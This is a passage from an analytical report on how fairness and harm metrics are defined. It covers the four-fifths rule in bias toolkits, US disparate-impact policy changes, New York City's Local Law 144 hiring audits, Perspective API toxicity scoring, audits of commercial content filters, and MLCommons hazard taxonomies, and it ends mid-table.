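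That is a single anecdote, and the download figures are not much better evidence of influence. They include repeated and automated installations, and they don't measure how many people ran the ratio or acted on the result. McKenna and Chen also worked for Parity, a company that assessed AI systems and stood to gain if clients believed free toolkits were not enough. None of this affects their main finding, which anyone can check by comparing the toolkits' documentation with the 1978 text.

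The toolkits' crude ratio is still useful. It is easy to compute and will catch a tool that selects men at twice the rate of women, which is better than running no check. The agencies adopted the rule for much the same reason, to help regulators with few staff decide where to look. But a pass does not prove that a system is lawful or fair, and the name "disparate impact" encourages users to think it does.

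The practice has only partly changed since then. Fairlearn's developers added a section to their user guide warning that people often misapply the four-fifths rule. But Mim still lists "Disparate Impact" among the most commonly used fairness metrics, three years after Watkins and colleagues asked researchers to drop the name. Mim also counted 62 public code repositories for fairness tools and found that developers were actively maintaining only 20. The rest can remain available for download with whatever thresholds they had when work on them stopped. Outside the toolkits, New York City's Local Law 144 made impact ratios part of a legal duty, and the World Privacy Forum, a research group, later found the four-fifths rule in AI governance tools used well outside US employment law.

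### A measure designed for judges

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) found that the European Court of Justice had never settled on one statistical test or threshold for indirect discrimination, the EU's nearest equivalent to disparate impact. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large. Wachter and her co-authors thought this flexibility was worth keeping, and looked for a statistic that would inform judges without deciding the case for them.

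"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposed conditional demographic disparity. The calculation subtracts a group's share of the people accepted from its share of the people rejected. In the example with groups A and B, group B made up 68 of the 118 people the tool rejected (58%) and 32 of the 82 it accepted (39%). The disparity is 0.19, so group B is over-represented among the rejected. The analyst then divides the applicants by some relevant characteristic, such as the job they applied for, repeats the calculation within each category, and averages the results, weighted by category size.

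The second step can eliminate the measured disparity. If the analyst divides the 200 applicants into qualified and unqualified, group B makes up 29% of both the rejected and the accepted among qualified people, and 62% of both among unqualified people. The disparity within each category is zero, so the average is also zero. The gap of 0.19 disappears because the analyst decided that qualification was a legitimate way to sort people.

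Whether the sorting is legitimate depends on the case. Sorting by a professional licence that the job requires seems reasonable, but sorting by previous salary could hide the discrimination the check is meant to find. The average can also mislead, since a disparity against women in one department can cancel out a disparity against men in another. Wachter and her co-authors wanted courts to argue about these choices with the figures in front of them, and the measure works well for that purpose.

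Amazon included the measure in SageMaker Clarify, a bias-checking tool for customers of its cloud service. The customer names the column of data that divides people into categories, and the software calculates the measure. Many companies that would never have read the paper can therefore use a measure grounded in discrimination law. But an engineer at the deployer may choose the column, without an opposing party to object or a judge to rule on the choice. Clarify at least doesn't include a borrowed threshold. Anyone who wants a pass or fail result will have to add one, and Fairlearn's experience suggests where they might look for it.

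### The 1978 guidelines since April 2025

While developers were copying the four-fifths rule into software, the US government turned against the guidelines that the rule came from. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the commission's new enforcement plan and pointed to the biases AI hiring tools can contain.

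In February 2026 the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the commission's reading of disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that both the reading and the guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to protect themselves, and that disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

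On this view an employer has a much easier defence, because it would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests are related to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel also objected to how much proof the guidelines require from an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact. The guidelines list 19, 25 or 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study the employer uses to validate a test.

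The objection about race-based decisions has some force against bias toolkits in particular, because several of them offer methods that alter data or scores until the ratio is acceptable. An employer that used one to lower the cut-off for group B would see the toolkit report an improvement but could be breaking the law, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

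But the argument goes too far if it treats every comparison of outcomes as a step towards quotas. An employer can also respond to a low ratio by removing, for everyone, a requirement that has nothing to do with the job. The statute penalises an employer that refuses an equally effective practice with less disparate impact, and an employer can hardly identify such a practice without comparing results by group. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can still count as evidence of intent. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the useful question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to ask that question about AI.

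The agencies that jointly adopted the guidelines in 1978 have been dropping them one by one. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, cited the Justice Department's opinion when it removed them from its regulations, but kept its requirement that selection methods be job-related. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the removal left the commission's version in force for private employers. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, effective 26 October, withdrew rules for federal contractors, including the part that contained the department's copy of the guidelines.

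The commission's version matters most to private companies. In July 2026 the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the commission planned to issue a final rule in November that would rescind it from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The guidelines formally remain in place until a final rule takes effect, but the commission no longer investigates the kind of discrimination they describe.

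A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records by race, sex and ethnicity needed to analyse a selection procedure. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026) reports that the commission is also seeking to end the annual workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers submit. For anyone outside the company, this could matter more than losing the threshold, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio or any of the other metrics without group data.

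None of this repeals the statute. Crowell & Moring point out that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws, some of which are becoming stricter. Courts might still treat the guidelines' methods as persuasive after the rescission, though Ogletree Deakins consider that an open question.

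The toolkits' threshold comes from a 1978 sentence describing how federal agencies would generally treat a ratio below 0.8. The main agency for private employers no longer opens investigations on that basis, but a program that returns "fail" at 0.79 will keep doing so until someone edits the code. Employers still have reason to run the check because they can lose private lawsuits. Ogletree Deakins advises them to keep analysing their workforce data, but to do it through their lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. An applicant whom the tool rejected would then have little chance of seeing the ratio or learning which groups the employer compared.

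## What happened when New York City wrote a bias metric into law?

The toolkits borrowed their ratio from guidelines that courts were free to ignore, but New York City made the calculation compulsory. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. If vendors have power because standards are vague, a law that fixes the formula should take much of that power away.

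The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, although the employer need not provide one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

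The Council told auditors to assess "disparate impact" by sex, race and ethnicity, but left the formula and other details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. After two drafts and two public hearings, the department chose the impact ratio. Auditors divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as under the 1978 guidelines, rather than by the majority's. They must calculate the ratio for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

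### Selection tools and scoring tools

Some tools pick the candidates who go forward, and for these the auditor compares ordinary selection rates. Other tools only produce a score, and the employer decides how high a score is high enough. The department therefore defined a scoring rate to take the place of the selection rate:

*scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ all people in the group*

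The rule gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men (75%), so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

The median is a convenient cut-off for an auditor, but an employer with many applicants will rarely interview half of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. Fifty of the men score 90 and the rest score 40, while 50 of the women score 60 and the rest score 30. The median is 50, half of each sex scores above it, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But an employer that interviews only applicants who score over 70 will see 50 men and no women.

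Holistic AI, a company that audits hiring tools, raised this problem before the department finished the rule, warning in a January 2023 comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that the metric could be misleading when scores clustered around two values. The final rule still used the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, which would cover any cut-off an employer chose.

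### A ratio without a passing score

The department took the ratio from the 1978 guidelines but not the four-fifths threshold. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.33 could publish that figure and keep using the tool. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the department's guidance, employers need not act on audit results. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected applicant might use the published ratio in a lawsuit.

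According to Wright and colleagues, publishing the audits was supposed to let job seekers avoid tools they distrusted, which would give employers and vendors a reason to use fairer ones. This could work only if applicants could find the audits and the audits described the tool the employer used.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public collection kept by the city, and some organisations had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

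At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always in a breakdown by race or by race and sex together. This doesn't mean half the tools discriminated, because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for tiny groups, and one can easily be low by chance. In the rule's sample audit of a selection tool, the ratio for Native American women is 0.79 because the tool selected seven of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Wright and colleagues studied fewer reports and found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, which is compatible with about half of all audits containing a low one.

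The quality of the data is a more serious worry. The rule requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use, unless there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase it does not define. An auditor without enough records may use test data, which the rule defines only as data that is not historical. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found some in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, and some that gave every group the same selection rate. With enough invented applicants, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

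Historical data can mislead too, because the rule lets auditors pool records from several employers. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' records, even if it plans to set a much higher cut-off than they did. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results appeared to be the same. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit included.

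The city declined to set a passing score in the law, so in some audits private companies decided what was good enough. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Another audit, which relied entirely on test data, came with a dashboard that coloured every result green.

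### Which group is the comparison?

Fifty-four per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1. This should be impossible, because the rule defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, whose way of aggregating data sometimes led it to divide by a rate that was not the highest. In another case, the auditor seems to have looked for the highest rate only among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. The rule lets auditors leave smaller groups out of the ratio calculations, but this auditor still reported a ratio for a small group with a higher rate, which produced a result above 1.

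The choice of comparison group can determine whether a group's ratio falls below four-fifths. Suppose a tool selects 40% of the majority group, 60% of a second group and 33% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.55 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 0.83 if the auditor divides by the majority's rate.

If the second group contains 200 of 1,000 applicants, the rule clearly requires 0.55. But if it contains only five people, three of whom the tool selected, its 60% selection rate means very little, and 0.83 is probably the better guide to how the third group fared. The 2% exclusion is a sensible answer to this problem, but it is optional, so one auditor could publish 0.55 and another 0.83 from the same data, and both would have followed the rule.

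### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not how the tool treated them.

Gerchick and colleagues used the reported numbers to calculate how far the missing people could change each ratio. They took one group at a time and assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to it. If *x* is the number of people with missing data, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

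*lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)*

*highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)*

They then divided both limits by the reported rate of the most selected group. Suppose an audit covers 500 people of known race, including 100 from group B, of whom the tool selected 45. The most selected group has a rate of 50%, so group B's reported ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and its ratio would be 0.60. If the tool had instead selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.27.

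By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case cannot hold for every group at once, because the same missing people cannot belong to all of them, and Gerchick and colleagues accept that it is unlikely. They also tried a milder assumption, that the mix of groups among the missing people was similar to that among the known applicants. In the example, ten of the 50 missing people would then belong to group B, and its lowest possible ratio would be 0.82. Across all the ratios, the share that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. They doubt this assumption as well, since earlier research suggests that people who withhold such information are not a typical sample.

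Auditors could easily narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50, at most 30 rejected people could be missing from group B's figures, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.69.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the department's rule defines that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40%, and the CV and a written test at 30% each, needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it does not need one, although the software is the same and applicants may notice no difference.

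Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law's definition, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge that decision. They had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, sent their notices by email, or posted the audit on a page that was hard to find. Some may have seen their audit results and kept them private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

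Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more, and no federal guidance protects an employer that publishes a bad ratio. They suggest that the published ratios may look so good because employers have discretion, since one with a poor result can reconsider how much weight it gives the score.

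Groves and colleagues, whose research Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found that industry lobbying had helped shape the law's definition of a covered tool. Auditors told the researchers that they had struggled to get the data they needed, and feared that the law left so much room for interpretation that bad actors could pick favourable data or comply only on paper. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

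### Two readings of the same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits.

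The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public postings. Both offices were working from the same rule, which included the formula. The Comptroller blamed much of the difference on the department's failure to use its own review procedure or consult the city's technology office.

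The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had restricted it to acting on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations, to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The 17 findings therefore remain the opinion of the Comptroller, who cannot enforce the law, and the department has not determined whether most of them are violations. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no authority to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

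Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP under its commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But the pending rules it lists concern hidden fees and chatbots, and DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, showed no amendment to the hiring rule as of August 2026.

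### What the formula made possible

Writing the formula down did make errors visible. Gerchick and colleagues could recognise a ratio above 1 as an error because the rule specifies the denominator. They could calculate their limits for missing data because auditors had to disclose how many people they left out. A user of a fairness toolkit doesn't have to disclose this, and can change the comparison group without anyone outside the company finding out.

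The required breakdowns also expose disparities that a simpler check would miss. In the "culture fit" example, the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but 0.33 for Asian women. The department also had to propose its definitions in public, where vendors, auditors and civil liberties groups could object to them. Few vendors allow this for the metrics they choose. The department changed the scoring formula between the first and second drafts, and later added a requirement to report unknown applicants.

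The city's law requires auditors to test the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers must report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission each year. The commission is now trying to end those reports. If it succeeds, New York will still define the impact ratio, but the department may have to decide which groups auditors must compare.

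## Who defines harm when a company uses another company's content filter?

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to propose its formula in public before any auditor could use it. A newspaper that wants to keep abuse out of its comments, or a company that wants its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, usually has no official formula to follow. If it uses another company's content filter, which is software that scores text for harm, the vendor has already decided what counts as harm.

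For almost a decade, the best-known filter of this kind was Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A website sent Perspective a comment and got back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". The service was free, publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and by 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it, and describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

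### Two definitions of toxicity

Jigsaw's customer page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The crowdworkers who labelled the training data had different instructions. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes those instructions, which covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing their views.

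Hartmann and colleagues point out that the "or" changes the test. Under the published definition, a comment had to meet both conditions to be toxic, but under the instructions either one was enough. Calling a football manager an idiot in a thread where everyone enjoys such arguments is rude but will not drive anyone away, so the comment is toxic only under the instructions. The same is true of a polite but gruesome account of surgery that might drive readers away. The model learned from the labels, so customers who relied on the published definition got a filter that applied a broader one.

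The published definition was also open to dispute. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers engaged. Jigsaw's definition could still hold, because the target of an insult may leave while onlookers stay, but whether a comment counts as toxic then depends on which reader the labeller has in mind. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Jigsaw had at least ten crowdworkers rate each comment and merged their ratings into one label, but did not publish who the crowdworkers were.

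Customers could also choose models that Jigsaw had trained on moderation decisions at the New York Times. One of these estimated how likely the Times's moderators were to reject a comment, and Rieder and Skop report that other news outlets used it to promote high-quality discussion. Those outlets were relying on the Times's editorial judgement. The moderators had invented their tags years earlier for internal use, and a former Times editor told Rieder and Skop that they would have made finer distinctions if they had known the tags would train a model.

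### What a score of 0.8 meant

Jigsaw described the score as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic. The score did not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognised could score higher than a veiled threat. It could also mislead as a likelihood, because Jigsaw had normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and few real forums have that proportion.

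Suppose that, in such a dataset, 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic. A toxic comment is then four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. In a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the toxic share of the comments with that score is

*(0.05 × 4) ÷ (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.17*

About five in six of these comments would be harmless, so a forum that deleted them all because it thought each was 80% likely to be toxic would mostly be deleting legitimate speech.

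Perspective also scored each text without any information about the speaker or what they were replying to. It processed only the first 501 characters, and Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation did not mention this limit.

Jigsaw let customers decide what to do with a score. The Spanish newspaper *El País* used scores to warn people before they posted. Other sites could sort comments for human moderators, or publish low-scoring ones without review. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation because any model makes mistakes. It also released Tune, a browser extension that let readers choose how much toxicity to see.

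Researchers usually needed a yes or no, so they picked a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. The guidance on thresholds applied only to particular tasks and collections of text, and Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often did not report which threshold they used. RealToxicityPrompts is a widely used set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code does not.

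### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time. A filter has to be updated because slurs and coded insults change. But customers could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Under the published scores, from 2020, 21,744 prompts were toxic. In February 2023, Perspective rated only 11,676 of the dataset's prompts as toxic. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues put the net fall at 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the two totals give 46%.

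Many of the changes were improvements. The old model gave a score of 0.87 to the start of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the new one gave it 0.01. The new model also caught some plain obscenities that the old one had missed. The harm came from comparing old scores with new ones. The published worst-case toxicity for one technique for making language models less toxic was 33.2%, but it fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output a few months later.

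Model rankings also changed. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, kept the scores each model had received when it was added. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models. Thirteen got a different result on the main toxicity measure, which led to 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd with the same output. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the old ranking was still a fair guide to them.

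A forum that blocked every comment scoring above 0.7 had a similar problem. Its written rule stayed the same, but the rule could block different comments each time Jigsaw retrained the model.

### One tool as filter and examiner

Before training language models, some developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to score the text they had collected and removed what it flagged. After training, developers and researchers used Perspective to measure how toxic a model's output was.

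Researchers have found that Perspective and academic classifiers can mistake African-American English for abuse. Suppose one developer removes the text Perspective flags before training a model, and another keeps it. The first model rarely writes in that dialect, while the second sometimes does. When Perspective scores the output of both models, it repeats the mistake and rates the second as more toxic. The first developer gets a better score for having removed harmless text, though its model may also have become worse at understanding people who write in that dialect, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

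Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers, then tested them on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. A classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that, for much of the field, toxicity came to mean whatever scored above Perspective's threshold. They acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative. The papers show that people used Perspective for both training and testing, but nobody has measured how much harm this did.

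### Why so much is known about Perspective's faults

Jigsaw helped outsiders find many of these problems by publishing descriptions of its models, some of its training data and its own tests for bias. In one of those tests, an early model scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce such errors. It also drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless Wikipedia text containing them to the training data, though this meant Jigsaw chose which groups' names to correct for.

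Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the amount of criticism Perspective received as evidence that it was worse than its competitors, because vendors that publish less give researchers less to criticise.

The closure will make the remaining questions harder to answer, because nobody will be able to rescore old text or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Jigsaw will not help customers migrate, and some may turn to Detoxify, a popular open-source alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reproduces much of Jigsaw's definition.

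### Five filters on the same text

For an earlier audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to Perspective and competing filters from Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They used four existing collections of labelled English text, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The table gives the results for two of them. Civil Comments consists of longer comments with mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults.

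| Filter | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five filters missed more implied hate than explicit hate. Google Cloud's filter missed very little explicit hate but flagged more than half of the harmless comments. That could be reasonable if a person reviews every flagged comment, but a site that deletes them automatically would lose a lot of ordinary conversation. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself had published, and much worse on SBIC, whose creators were looking for something different.

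Some of the errors come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-generated and implicit hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Yet its scores separated the two fairly well, with a hateful sentence outscoring a harmless one about 83% of the time. A customer could have caught many more hateful sentences by lowering the threshold, though this would also have flagged more harmless ones. But Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that only Jigsaw offered much guidance on how to set a threshold. Google Cloud told its customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

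Results also varied by the group a text was about. Google Cloud's filter flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 harmless sentences. On a measure of how well a filter's scores separate hateful from harmless text, where guessing would give 50%, Microsoft's filter got 71% for ToxiGen sentences about women and 49% for those about LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's filter got at least 82% for every group in ToxiGen.

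The auditors tested whether the names of groups were themselves raising the scores by replacing the name of a minority group in each sentence with that of a majority group. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase would block a sentence that would otherwise have scored 0.35. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score, which may leave that group less protected. OpenAI's filter seemed the least affected by these swaps.

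The auditors then read about 2,000 of the errors. The filters had often flagged people who were answering hate speech, reclaiming a slur or mentioning a group neutrally. Neutral mentions made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms in the sample and 6% of Perspective's, a difference that may reflect Jigsaw's work on identity terms. Because these are shares of each filter's false alarms, they do not show which filter flagged neutral mentions more often. Between 19% and 28% of the hateful texts each filter missed were implicit.

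The auditors disagreed with some of the labels they were testing against. They judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed hate speech was not hateful. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement about what counts as hate speech, which a more accurate model would not remove.

### What today's defaults decide

The audit describes the filters as they were in 2024, and vendors have changed them since. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page for developers, lists a model dated 26 September 2024, a month after the tests ended. OpenAI describes training a filter on pairs of sentences that differ only in their subject, such as a group of people in one and a "black blanket" in the other. This should teach the filter that words like "black" are not hateful in themselves.

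OpenAI's current filter scores text in 13 categories and gives an overall verdict on whether it is "flagged", but OpenAI does not state in its guide what score triggers a flag. It tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that customers who have set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only a "latest" version that can change without notice. However, the reference page also lists a dated version, so customers can apparently avoid unannounced changes.

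Microsoft makes more of the decision in advance. Its filter for the language models it hosts sorts harmful text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Microsoft blocks anything at medium or above, in both the user's request and the model's answer. Customers can change this threshold, but those who keep the default accept Microsoft's view of what counts as medium.

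Microsoft's definition of medium violence includes historical references to the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification", while its definition of safe text covers violent terms used in history and education. A pupil's question about the Holocaust could fit either definition. The default setting blocks medium violence and allows safe text, so the label determines whether the pupil gets an answer.

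A customer who wants to change the threshold may also get the direction wrong. Microsoft's guide to severity levels labels the "low" setting the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive, but "low" is the strictest because it blocks everything from low severity upwards. A school administrator who trusted the labels and chose "high" to get the strictest filter would get one that blocks only the most severe content.

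The two vendors also divide up harm differently. Microsoft's example of medium-severity hate is a statement that employers should not hire old people. OpenAI's definition of hate lists race, gender, religion, disability and several other characteristics, but not age. OpenAI classes hostility towards groups outside the list as harassment. OpenAI has a category for advice on committing crimes, with shoplifting as an example, while none of Microsoft's four categories obviously covers shoplifting. A company that switched vendors would therefore change its content policy, even if nobody there had decided to.

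### A shared list of harms

A hazard taxonomy is the list of harm categories that a content filter or safety test recognises. If vendors used the same one, customers could compare their filters more easily. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with members from industry and academia, has tried to create a shared taxonomy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that a working group drew it up over ten weeks, refining the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts. The group considered existing taxonomies unsuitable because they had gaps, but found similar categories when it compared its own with 17 others. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, both have a category for hate, but it is evidently harder to agree on what belongs in a category than on its name.

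The group wanted the list to become an international standard. In *AILuminate* (2025), which presents version 1.0, it also aimed to increase adoption and reasoned that a taxonomy had to be simple to be widely accepted. The 12 hazards in that version are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, defamation and sexual content. Because the list leaves out ordinary rudeness, a newspaper that replaced Perspective with a filter built on it might block bomb-making instructions but allow personal insults.

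MLCommons' list of harm categories has spread mainly through guard models, which label another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, assigns unsafe text to one of MLCommons' categories. A developer who installs it with these categories adopts MLCommons' list without ever dealing with MLCommons, though Llama Guard can also use a different list supplied by the developer. The paper uses the same list for a safety test in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, partly to stay compatible with other work. It notes that several organisations still prefer their own definitions.

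Even developers who adopt the standard may alter it. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) compressed the 12 hazards into seven categories for a filter meant to be small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

| New category | MLCommons hazards it covers |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
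| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
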